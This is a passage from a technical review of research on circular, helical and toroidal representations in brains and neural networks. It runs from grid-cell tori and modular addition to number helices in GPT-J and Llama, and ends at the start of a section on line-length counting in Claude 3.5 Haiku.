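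Recordings of a few dozen head-direction cells were enough to show that their joint activity moves around a ring. Grid cells, which encode an animal's position, required far more data. Each grid cell fires at many locations, arranged in a hexagonal lattice across the floor, and the cells belong to groups called modules. *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) explains why a module's activity should form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In its model, all the cells in a module have the same spacing and orientation, so their lattices differ only by a shift. The module's activity therefore repeats whenever the animal moves one lattice step in either of two directions. One rhombus of floor contains every state the module can be in, and joining its opposite sides gives the torus.

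Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for this torus in three rats. They recorded 7,671 neurons over four sessions and identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each. They reduced the activity of one module to six principal components, then used a nonlinear method to reduce it to three dimensions, and the resulting plot looked like a torus.

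They measured the shape with persistent cohomology, which places a ball around every data point, grows all the balls at the same rate, and records how long each hole in the resulting solid lasts before it fills in. Holes caused by noise tend to close quickly. A torus should have four long-lasting features: one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had these four features, and each lasted longer than anything in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

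A shape in neural activity might still be a copy of a shape in the input, as the ring of months was in the autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues. Gardner and colleagues checked whether this was true of the torus. They put the rats on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the lattices of individual cells, but the torus remained. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted a cell's firing in the open arena better than the rat's actual position did. The torus also appeared while the rats were asleep and not moving around, in five modules during REM sleep and four during slow-wave sleep.

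These results favor the continuous attractor network theory, in which connections among the cells confine their joint activity to a small, continuous set of patterns. Models in which the cells only pass on their inputs don't predict that the torus survives sleep. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* later reported the torus in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads held still. The connections may not fully explain the torus, since *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) found that neural oscillations play a key role in making it appear.

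### Object manifolds

Other neuroscientists use the word "manifold" in a different sense, for the set of all responses that a population of neurons gives to one object, such as a dog seen from every angle and at every size. This set is now usually called an object manifold. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) studied how many of these manifolds a simple linear readout can tell apart.

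Suppose *P* object manifolds lie in a space of *N* neurons, and each object has one of two class labels, chosen at random. The readout succeeds if a flat boundary leaves every manifold entirely on its correct side. The classification capacity is the largest ratio *P*/*N* at which the readout nearly always succeeds, for large *P* and *N*. If each manifold is a single point, the capacity is 2, so 1,000 neurons can classify about 2,000 objects.

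At the other extreme, each manifold fills an entire flat subspace with *D* dimensions. The boundary must then run parallel to every direction in every subspace, which uses up *PD* of the *N* dimensions. The remaining *N* − *PD* dimensions have to separate *P* points, so at capacity *P* = 2(*N* − *PD*), which gives

$$\frac{P}{N} = \frac{2}{1+2D}$$

For manifolds that fill planes, the capacity is 0.4 objects per neuron, or 400 objects for 1,000 neurons. Rings of finite size that lie in planes have a capacity between 0.4 and 2, which approaches 2 as the rings shrink. For manifolds of other shapes, Chung and colleagues derived an effective radius and an effective dimension that largely determine the capacity.

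*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) measured these quantities in AlexNet and VGG-16, two networks that classify photographs. Between AlexNet's input pixels and the last layer before its output, the average effective dimension of an object manifold fell from above 80 to about 20. The effective radius, measured relative to the distance between manifolds, fell from above 1.4 to 0.8, and capacity rose. An AlexNet with random weights showed very little of this improvement, so nearly all of it came from training.

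The networks shrank these manifolds because their task was to name the object. The dog's angle is irrelevant to that task, so the ideal object manifold is a single point. On a feature manifold, by contrast, position is information that the network needs to keep. A network trained to report which way the dog is facing would have to preserve the variation that AlexNet learned to suppress.

Researchers can also define an object manifold simply by grouping inputs by object, even in raw pixels, whereas describing a feature manifold makes a claim about what the network represents. For example, *A manifold neural population code for space in hippocampal coactivity dynamics* applied the theory of capacity to recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region with many place cells, and treated each recording of an animal in one enclosure as a manifold. This analysis measures how well the neurons distinguish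 between enclosures. A study of the feature manifold in the same data would examine how the neurons represent the animal's position within an enclosure.

### A sparse code as a tiling

*The Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Paiton and Olshausen, 2018) gave an early account of how a sparse dictionary represents a continuous variable. It used sparse coding, an older method that, like an SAE, rebuilds each input from a few dictionary elements. Sparse coding determines how much of each element to use by solving an optimization problem for every input, whereas an SAE uses a trained encoder. When the inputs are patches of natural images, most of the learned elements look like short edges, each with its own location, orientation and size.

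Chen and colleagues proposed treating each dictionary element as a point on a smooth four-dimensional manifold, with two coordinates for location, one for orientation and one for scale. They call the dictionary a "discrete tiling" of this manifold. Real edges occur at every angle, but the dictionary has elements for only a limited number of angles, so neighboring elements must be combined to represent the angles in between. An edge at 37°, for instance, might activate elements at 30° and 45°. A patch with three edges would then activate three clusters of elements, and the number of active elements would overstate the number of edges in it.

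A dictionary is an unordered list, however, and nothing in the list indicates that the elements at 30° and 45° are neighbors. Chen and colleagues recovered this information from video. As an edge turns, activity passes from one element to the next, so elements that are active in successive frames are likely to be close together on the manifold. Let $\alpha_t$ be the sparse code of the frame at time *t*. The sparse manifold transform looks for a matrix *P* that places each frame halfway between the frames before and after it:

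$$P\alpha_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2}P\alpha_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}P\alpha_{t+1}$$

Each column of *P* gives one dictionary element a location in the new space. An additional constraint rules out the useless solution in which *P* is zero.

They tested the method on video patches of 20 by 20 pixels, with a dictionary of 4,000 elements and a matrix that compressed each code to 200 numbers. The sparse codes changed erratically from frame to frame, but the compressed codes changed smoothly and still contained enough information to rebuild the frames well. Elements close together in the compressed space were more alike in length and orientation than elements with similar pixels.

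Chen and colleagues argue that no linear map could have produced such smooth paths if the sparse codes had changed at random as the image moved. The result is therefore good evidence that the dictionary was sampling something continuous. But the dictionary was trained on images, not on another network's activations, and the method depends on inputs that change smoothly over time.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

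InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has neurons that behave much like head-direction cells. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons that respond to curved lines, all in one layer of the network. When they rotated images of curves and plotted the responses, each neuron had a bell-shaped tuning curve around its own preferred orientation. As one neuron's response faded, another's rose, and together they covered the full circle of orientations. This is value coding in Thorpe's sense, although nobody designed the network to use it.

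The neurons responded to drawn curves as well as to photographs, largely regardless of color and brightness. Some drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above a neuron's average. A follow-up article, *Curve Circuits* (2021), used the weights to explain how the network computes these responses. It also presented a set of hand-built curve detectors that behaved similarly, which is strong evidence that the explanation is correct.

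The ten tuning curves covered the orientations unevenly, though, leaving two large gaps and some smaller ones. Cammarata and colleagues noted that "double curve" neurons help to fill the gaps. Each of these neurons responds to two very different orientations, so they looked like a case of superposition.

Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the early layers of InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Some of the dictionary features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations in the gaps between those neurons' orientations. One double-curve neuron split mainly into three dictionary features, one for each of its two orientations and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the double feature weakened and the single ones grew stronger, so the double feature was probably a flaw in the SAE.

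Gorton regards the new detectors as features that superposition had hidden. But if the network represents orientation on a continuous ring, an SAE with eight dictionary features per neuron would probably place some of them between the ten known orientations, even if the network doesn't treat those in-between orientations as separate features. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and Gorton describes the paper as a very early report based on examples.

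### When a network divides a circle into units

Before Gorton's analysis, Chris Olah and Josh Batson asked why a network would represent a continuous variable with separate units. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2023, they pointed out that InceptionV1 used about ten neurons to represent a curve's orientation, although it could have used one neuron to store the angle or two to store its sine and cosine.

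Their toy model adapts the compression experiment from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in a version where the network rebuilds its list of features through a ReLU. In the original experiment the features were independent. Olah and Batson instead arranged a large number of features at equal intervals around a circle, so that neighboring features respond to similar data. To create an example, they chose a random angle θ and a random magnitude *m*. The feature at angle φ then has the value

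$$x_\phi = \begin{cases} m\cos\!\left(\dfrac{\phi-\theta}{\ell}\right) & \text{if } \dfrac{|\phi-\theta|}{\ell} \le \dfrac{\pi}{2} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The length scale ℓ sets how finely the network has to distinguish positions on the circle. With ℓ = 1, every feature within 90° of θ is active, which is half the circle. With ℓ = 0.2, only features within 18° are active. In the second case, if θ is 40° and *m* is 2, the feature at 40° has the value 2, the one at 49° has 1.41, and the one at 58° has 0.

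At ℓ = 1, a network can solve this problem perfectly with a plain circle, storing only the two numbers *m* cos θ and *m* sin θ. Their inner product with (cos φ, sin φ) is *m* cos(φ − θ), and the ReLU removes the negative half, which leaves the required list. The same two numbers aren't enough when ℓ is small, because the rebuilt bump is still half a circle wide. Subtracting a constant before the ReLU would make it narrower, but the right constant depends on *m*, which varies between examples. A network must therefore use more dimensions to get finer resolution without errors.

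Olah and Batson varied ℓ and observed what they call emergent discretization, in which the network represents a continuous range of features as a set of discrete units. They had seen hints of it in other problems, and speculated that it might be what researchers mean by "features". If so, the discrete units would be part of the network itself, and an SAE that found them would be describing the network correctly.

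Olah and Batson also warned that the discretization at the smallest length scale might be an optimization failure. The network may have settled on discrete units when a continuous arrangement would have given a lower loss. If so, the toy model would do little to explain why InceptionV1 has curve detectors or to predict what a better-trained network would do. They described the results as extremely preliminary and called for more research on this point.

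### Circles that do arithmetic

The best evidence that an artificial network computes with a circle comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 is 7. Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that the embeddings of the numbers form a circle in networks that learned to generalize on this task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the full algorithm that a small transformer uses to do the addition.

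The transformer places each number *a* on a circle at the angle α = 2π*ka*/113, where the whole number *k* is called the frequency. Adding *b* then means rotating by the corresponding angle β. The network gets the coordinates of the result from standard identities:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

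It scores each possible answer *c*, at angle γ, by cos(α + β − γ), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

One circle would separate the correct answer from the closest wrong ones by a very narrow margin, since those score about 0.998. But each frequency arranges the numbers around its circle in a different order, so the closest wrong answers differ between circles, and the correct answer stands out once the network adds up the scores. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their transformers.

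Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by removing particular frequencies from the network and measuring the effect, which few other studies of the time did for a geometric shape. They also used the algorithm to explain grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. The circular mechanism grew gradually while the network still relied mostly on memorized answers, and accuracy on new examples jumped when training removed those answers.

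A circular representation does not determine which algorithm a network uses, however. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* cites work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. Modular addition is also an unusually favorable case for finding circles, because the problem is circular and the network has nothing else to learn. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the Fourier method as specific to this task and extends the approach to other mathematical groups, where rotations of a circle are not enough.

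### A helix and a fractal in transformers

GPT-2 contains a curve, though it was trained on ordinary text rather than on a circular task. The model adds a learned vector to each token's embedding to mark the token's position in the text. The smallest GPT-2 has 1,024 of these vectors, with 768 numbers each. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that they form a helix, although a single direction would be enough to count from 0 to 1,023. Three principal components account for 90% of the vectors' variance.

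Eight of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia plotted had a clear helix. The exception was the largest of OpenAI's four models. The five models trained at Stanford had shakier helices with more turns. In the OpenAI models, roughly the first 100 positions seemed to use a somewhat different subspace from the rest.

Yedidia could not explain why the model's position vectors form a helix. Readers of the post suggested that layer normalization, a step that rescales vectors before each layer processes them, would erase much of the information in a vector's length. Positions along a ray from the origin differ only in length, so the model would have to distinguish them by angle instead. If the vectors must also stay near the origin and far enough apart to distinguish, the line of positions would have to curl up. Gibson (2025) found some support for this idea in three GPT-2 models, where the lengths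 of the position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 tokens. None of this establishes what GPT-2 does with the helix, and newer models no longer add position vectors of this kind.

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) predicted a shape before looking for it, whereas the researchers who studied the helix saw the shape first and looked for an explanation afterwards. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from a process whose internal state is hidden. If the process has three possible states, an ideal observer reading the sequence can express its belief about the current state as three probabilities, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Because the probabilities add up to 1, every such belief is a point in a triangle, and each new token moves the point.

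For a process called Mess3, the beliefs that an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Although the transformer received only the tokens and never the hidden states, Shai and colleagues found a flat two-dimensional projection of its final residual stream that closely matched the predicted fractal. A fractal is not a manifold in the mathematical sense, but position within the triangle encodes a continuous quantity, as position on a manifold does. The match is impressive because the prediction was so detailed. It establishes that a linear map can recover the beliefs from the residual stream. Nanda and colleagues went further by using ablations to test whether their network uses what it represents.

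## Circles, helices and curves found in language models

A language model represents many thousands of other features alongside any circle, unlike a network trained only on modular addition. Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for such shapes without choosing concepts in advance.

They reasoned that an SAE is unlikely to cover a plane of weekdays with just two dictionary features, because both would have to be active for nearly every day. The sparsity penalty favors many features spread around the plane, with only a few active at a time. Neighbors in such a set have similar writing directions, so clustering by cosine similarity should bring them together. The search had three steps:

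1. Group the SAE's dictionary features by the cosine similarity of their writing directions.
2. Run text through the SAE with every dictionary feature outside one cluster set to zero, and keep the reconstructions of tokens that activate the cluster.
3. Apply PCA to those reconstructions and look for shapes, either by eye or with the reducibility indices.

Researchers sorted about 25,000 dictionary features from layer 7 of the smallest GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters. Days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a ring. For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 dictionary features to its two nearest neighbors, cut every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the 2,700 clusters and again found rings of days and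 months. Mistral's rings also had points between the named days and months. Tokens about the weekend fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January.

Engels and colleagues found no other clearly irreducible shape in Mistral, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them. The clustering may be too crude, and they test only two dimensions at a time. The clusters also depend on the similarity cutoff, since a low cutoff merges all the features into one cluster and a high one leaves each feature on its own.

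### Changing the day on the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the rings by writing prompts that require modular arithmetic, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They tried every starting day with one to seven days added, and every starting month with one to twelve months added.

| Model | Correct weekdays (of 49) | Correct months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
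| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 of the day prompts and 12 of the month prompts right. GPT-2 therefore has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, so finding a circle in a model's activations doesn't show that the model calculates with it. The two larger models do much better on these prompts, yet they fail at the same sums in mathematical notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)". Of Mistral's 19 wrong answers on the month prompts, 17 were one month early.

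In their main experiment, Engels and colleagues replaced the starting day inside the model. They took the activations at the day's token, reduced them to five principal components, and fitted a linear probe that placed each day at its own angle on a circle. For the prompt about two days from Monday, they could swap Monday's point for Thursday's ideal position and check whether the answer moved from Wednesday toward Saturday. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, in case the model also stored the day somewhere else. They computed the new point from the formula for a circle rather than taking it from a prompt about Thursday, so any success had to come from the point's two coordinates on the circle.

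They compared this with three alternatives: replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt, replacing only the five principal components, and replacing the whole activation with the average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, patching the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the Thursday one. It usually had a larger effect than patching the five principal components, but that comparison favors the circle, because the five-component patch left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other trace of the original day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

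A further test on layer 5 of Mistral moved the point over a grid of angles and distances from the center. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, as it should if the feature's direction gives the value and its length gives the intensity.

Moving the day within the plane from the SAE cluster also shifted the model toward the new answer. At layer 8, the average logit difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a probe fitted directly to the activations. (Logits are the scores from which a model computes its output probabilities, and a more negative difference means a stronger shift toward the new answer.) When Engels and colleagues used both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, while the directly fitted probe had almost no effect. Apparently, the SAE plane is stable across layers, while the direct probe had fitted something specific to layer 8.

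The evidence that the circle is continuous is weaker. The shifts for phrases such as "very late on Monday" come from plots of layer 30, and a second set of phrases about mornings and evenings gave the same pattern. Engels and colleagues did not insert those in-between points into the model. The grid test included in-between angles, but they recorded only which of the seven days scored highest.

These interventions show that the model reads the starting day from the circle, but not that it adds two days by rotating the circle. The evidence about the answer comes from a regression on Mistral's activations at the last token. At layer 29, the starting day and the number of days, treated separately, explained 70.4% of the variance, and adding a circle for the answer raised this to 84.6%. A circle for the answer is therefore present by that layer, but the regression doesn't show how the model produced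 it.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how language models calculate ordinary sums. They tested three models on all 10,000 additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

In GPT-J's activations after the first layer, the first principal component rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. A Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves, also found strong repetition every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns in one formula for the activation of a number *a*:

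$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\!\top}$$

The periods *T* are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix *C* maps the nine functions into activation space. A single period would give an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. With four periods, four circles share one straight axis, and the resulting curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but bends through many more dimensions.

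Each circle represents a different remainder. The number 37 sits 0.7 of a turn around the circle with period 10, which gives its last digit, and 0.37 of a turn around the circle with period 100. Adding 25 moves the point on each circle forward by 0.5 and 0.25 of a turn, respectively. On the first circle, 0.7 + 0.5 is 1.2 turns, the same position as 0.2, so the last digit is 2. On the second, 0.37 + 0.25 is 0.62. Together they give 62. This is the "clock" method that Nanda and colleagues found in their modular-addition network.

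Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the method through GPT-J in four stages:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last token.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

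To test the first stage, they changed the first number in a prompt, then patched in the helix formula's reconstruction of the original number's activation. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21. The true activation raised it by 8.34, nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. The helix also did better than the principal components on numbers left out of the fit. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. Removing the helix from the activation hurt the model's addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

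Tests also supported the later stages fairly well. At some layers, the nine-term helix for the sum was a better substitute for the last token's activation than 27 principal components were. About 1% of the MLP neurons were enough for the model to answer 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs of those neurons with sums of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* preserved roughly three quarters of their performance.

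GPT-J could in principle add numbers along the straight axis alone, but small errors in position would give wrong sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried this with a line that fitted the activations almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). For sums below 100, adding along the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was off by exactly 10 in over 70% of cases, which is also what one would expect from a code with a period of 10.

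Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLP layers combine two helices into a third. They suspect that the layers use the trigonometric identities for cos(*a* + *b*) and sin(*a* + *b*), which require multiplying coordinates, but they did not find that multiplication in the model. The principal components also worked better than the helix on three other tasks (division by 5 without remainders, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation), so the activations of numbers probably contain structure that the helix formula does not capture. Three-digit numbers seem to occupy a different region. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, perhaps because Llama's MLP layers have a different design.

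### Llama adds months as ordinary numbers

A model that represents the months on a circle and numbers on a helix could use either one to work out which month is six months after August. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses its number representation. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

They first located the step where the model does the addition. They trained a search procedure to find a small subspace at the last token that holds the starting month, and tested it by swapping the activations in that subspace between prompts. The swap almost always worked just before the layer 18 MLP, but its success rate was about 80 percentage points lower just after, which suggests that this MLP combines the month with the number. Results were similar at the same layer for weekdays, hours and plain addition.

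Feucht and colleagues found a circle for the starting month at the month's own token throughout the model. At the last token, where the addition happens, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

They then swapped the result of the calculation between tasks. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and such swaps worked at least 40% of the time across months, weekdays and hours. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt gave 14, or sometimes 114. These two outcomes made up more than 60% of cases, and the swap never produced the name of a month. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both lead to September. This is hard to reconcile with rotation around a circle of twelve, where 9 and 21 are the same point. In many cases the model seemed to add correctly even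 though its final answer was wrong. For example, it failed to name the month twenty months after October, but the swap often produced the correct sum, 30.

The sums use nearly the same periods as the helix: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for these periods on plain addition, then used them to change the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. This worked for all three, but only after they amplified the signal tenfold, so later layers may also rely on something else. They also found 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of its total, that do the addition in every task. These neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period.

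Llama 3.1 8B has one circle for the starting month and forms another for the answer, but between them it works with ordinary numbers. Engels and colleagues' conclusion that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks now looks too strong for this model. The earlier interventions are consistent with this, because moving the starting point from January to April would change the sum whatever method the model used to add. Feucht and colleagues did not study Mistral 7B, which may work differently.

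### Colors, dates and temperatures

Other concepts lie on curves too, though most of the evidence is descriptive. Modell and colleagues gave sentences containing the names of colors to an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a single vector. The vectors formed a loop in the order of the color wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. The 365 dates of the year formed another loop. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lay along an open, winding curve, almost exactly in chronological order.

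In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar shapes at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote template sentences in which only one thing varied, such as a person's age, a temperature, a day or a color, and applied PCA to the activations. Ages and temperatures formed smooth curves. Colors lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it and lightness forming a second dimension.

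They also averaged the activations for each value, for example all the "Wednesday" tokens, and moved the model's activation gradually from one average to the next. The output probabilities changed smoothly and predictably, both when the model named a color from its numerical code and when it described a temperature in words.

This is good evidence that the activations influence the output. It is weaker evidence for a curve, because a neural network is a continuous function. Moving gradually between any two activations will change its probabilities gradually, even if the model has separate directions for Wednesday and Thursday. Stronger evidence would be a path that passes through a value neither end represents, as when moving from cold to hot makes the model output "warm" on the way.

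### Why neighboring values have similar vectors

Researchers have proposed two explanations for these shapes. Modell and colleagues start with the distances between a concept's values, such as the number of days between two dates, and assume that the cosine similarity between two values' representations falls as the distance between the values grows.

Their result that path lengths on the manifold match path lengths in the concept follows from a short calculation. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity *c* are √(2 − 2*c*) apart. If the vectors for two close values, a distance *d* apart, have a similarity of about 1 − κ*d*², where κ is a constant, then the vectors are about √(2κ) × *d* apart. Adding up such small steps shows that the length of any path along the curve is proportional to its length in the concept.

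Modell and colleagues tested this by estimating distances along each curve from one data point to the next. The distances between dates closely matched the number of days between them (a correlation of 0.97). The match was weaker for colors. It failed at first for years, because recent years were too far apart on the curve, but became almost perfect (0.99) when they measured time as log(2019 − year), counting back from the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as that from 1900 to 1901. It makes sense for a model to distinguish recent years more finely, since people write more about them, but they chose this scale after the simpler one had failed.

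This account describes what distances on a manifold mean once similar values have similar vectors, but it doesn't explain how training produces that similarity. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the similarity to how often words occur together.

They studied simple word-embedding models, which learn only from pairs of words that appear near each other. Such a model in effect starts from a large table that records, for every pair of words, how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. The model compresses the table by keeping its strongest patterns (its leading eigenvectors). For months, the entries depend almost entirely on the gap between the two months, so January and March have about the same value as June and August. Each row of the table is then a copy of the row above,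 shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any table like this are sines and cosines. If *x* is a month's position in the year, scaled to run from −1 to 1, its coordinates are proportional to

$$a_1\cos \pi x,\quad a_1\sin \pi x,\quad a_2\cos 2\pi x,\quad a_2\sin 2\pi x,\ \dots \qquad a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls as the gap between months grows. The formula for $a_n$ assumes that it falls exponentially, as it roughly does in real text, and is exact only for a large number of evenly spaced words.

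The first two coordinates trace a circle. Later pairs oscillate faster and have smaller amplitudes. With σ = 1, the second pair is about 1/2 the size of the first, and the third pair is about 1/3 the size of the first. These later pairs bend the circle up and down, like the ripples that Modell and colleagues saw when they plotted a third component. For years, which don't wrap around, the same approach predicts an open curve. For places on a map, it predicts patterns that vary slowly from one region to the next. Karkada and colleagues found that the predictions match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models well.

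The circle doesn't require the months to occur together. Karkada and colleagues erased every entry for a pair of months from the co-occurrence table, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a ring. (They left out May, which has other meanings.) Many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse, so the rest of the vocabulary contains enough information to restore the order. A few highly seasonal words were enough to restore it, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. This result goes further than the autoencoder experiment of Prieto and colleagues, who attributed their ring to neighboring months occurring together.

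The two accounts don't fully agree. Similarity that falls exponentially with the gap has a sharp peak at zero, whereas Modell and colleagues assume a smooth one. Keeping only the slowest waves rounds off the peak, which may be one reason Modell and colleagues had to project their text embeddings onto a few principal components before the distances matched. The stretched scale for years also conflicts with the idea that co-occurrence depends only on the gap between two years.

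Karkada and colleagues proved their results for word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Their theory doesn't cover how large language models adapt to context. For example, the ring of months becomes rounder from layer to layer when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. Still, word statistics can explain why GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays even though it can't count days, because the shape can arise before the model uses it.

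### Arches and waves from PCA alone

PCA can also produce curves and oscillations from data that contain neither. Shinn showed that it tends to return waves when signals are smooth or slightly shifted in time, and Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this problem in neuroscience in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*.

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal *z*(*t*), but neuron *i* responds a little earlier or later, by τ*ᵢ*, and with its own strength *aᵢ*. For small shifts, the response is approximately

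$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

Although the neurons share only one signal, PCA then finds two main components, one shaped like the signal and one shaped like its slope. The two components trace a curve when plotted against each other. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* simulated six neurons of this kind and got a "horseshoe" in the first two components.

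According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), such phantom oscillations can be recognized because each component has its own frequency and the slower ones explain more of the variance. Karkada and colleagues predict the same pattern for months and years. There it reflects real similarities between the vectors, but it can arise just because neighboring values have similar vectors. A smooth arch in a PCA plot is therefore weak evidence that a model has built a curve for some purpose.

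The objection is strongest for the years of the twentieth century, which looked like a ring in the plots of Engels and colleagues although 1900 and 1999 are not neighbors. PCA would give a bent line for any smoothly changing sequence. The objection is weaker for the weekdays, because their ring closes only if Sunday's vector is also similar to Monday's. It is weaker still for the short periods of the number helix. On the circle with period 10, 37 is in the same place as 47 and directly opposite 42, whereas smoothness would put 37 closer to 42 than to 47. But the period of 100 is suspect, since it completes only one cycle over the numbers from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark were wary of such slow waves, and they included this one partly because people count in tens and hundreds.

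Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 judges whether one number is greater than another, and found its representations of the numbers from 0 to 100 arranged in a U. Engels and colleagues report that this curve was not causal, meaning it played no part in the computation, and that Hanna and colleagues had found it only in one type of prompt.

### Which shapes affect the output

The interventions on these shapes don't all test the same claim. A model may use a point's position without using the shape it lies on.

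| Shape | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | Engels and colleagues moved the starting day or month to another point on the circle | The answer shifted toward the new value. This supports the circle as a store for the starting value, not rotation as the method of adding. |
| Periodic codes for sums in Llama 3.1 8B | Feucht and colleagues swapped sums between date questions and plain addition, and steered the sums with periodic probes | The swapped sum often determined the answer, and the probes worked across tasks. |
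| Number helix in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B | Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's activation with its fitted helix | The helix carried most of the effect in addition. In GPT-J it did less well on some other tasks. |
| Curves for colors, temperatures and days in Llama 3.1 8B | Bhalla and colleagues moved activations between the averages for different values | The output changed smoothly. This supports an effect on the output more than it supports a curved shape. |
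| Years in GPT-2, and colors and dates in text embeddings | None by Modell and colleagues | Their use by the model is untested. |
| U-shaped curve for numbers in GPT-2 | Tested by Hanna and colleagues | The curve was not causal. |

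## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues studied a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku where position encodes the number of characters since the last line break. They traced the curve from the attention heads that build it to the prediction that depends on it. Most experiments on circles and helices in language models test one or two stages of a calculation.

### The line-breaking task

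Source code, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model that trains on them has to learn where the lines end. Even tiny models learn this. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that sorted the predictions of a model with 70 million parameters into clusters of related skills, and line breaks in fixed-width text formed one of the top 400 clusters.

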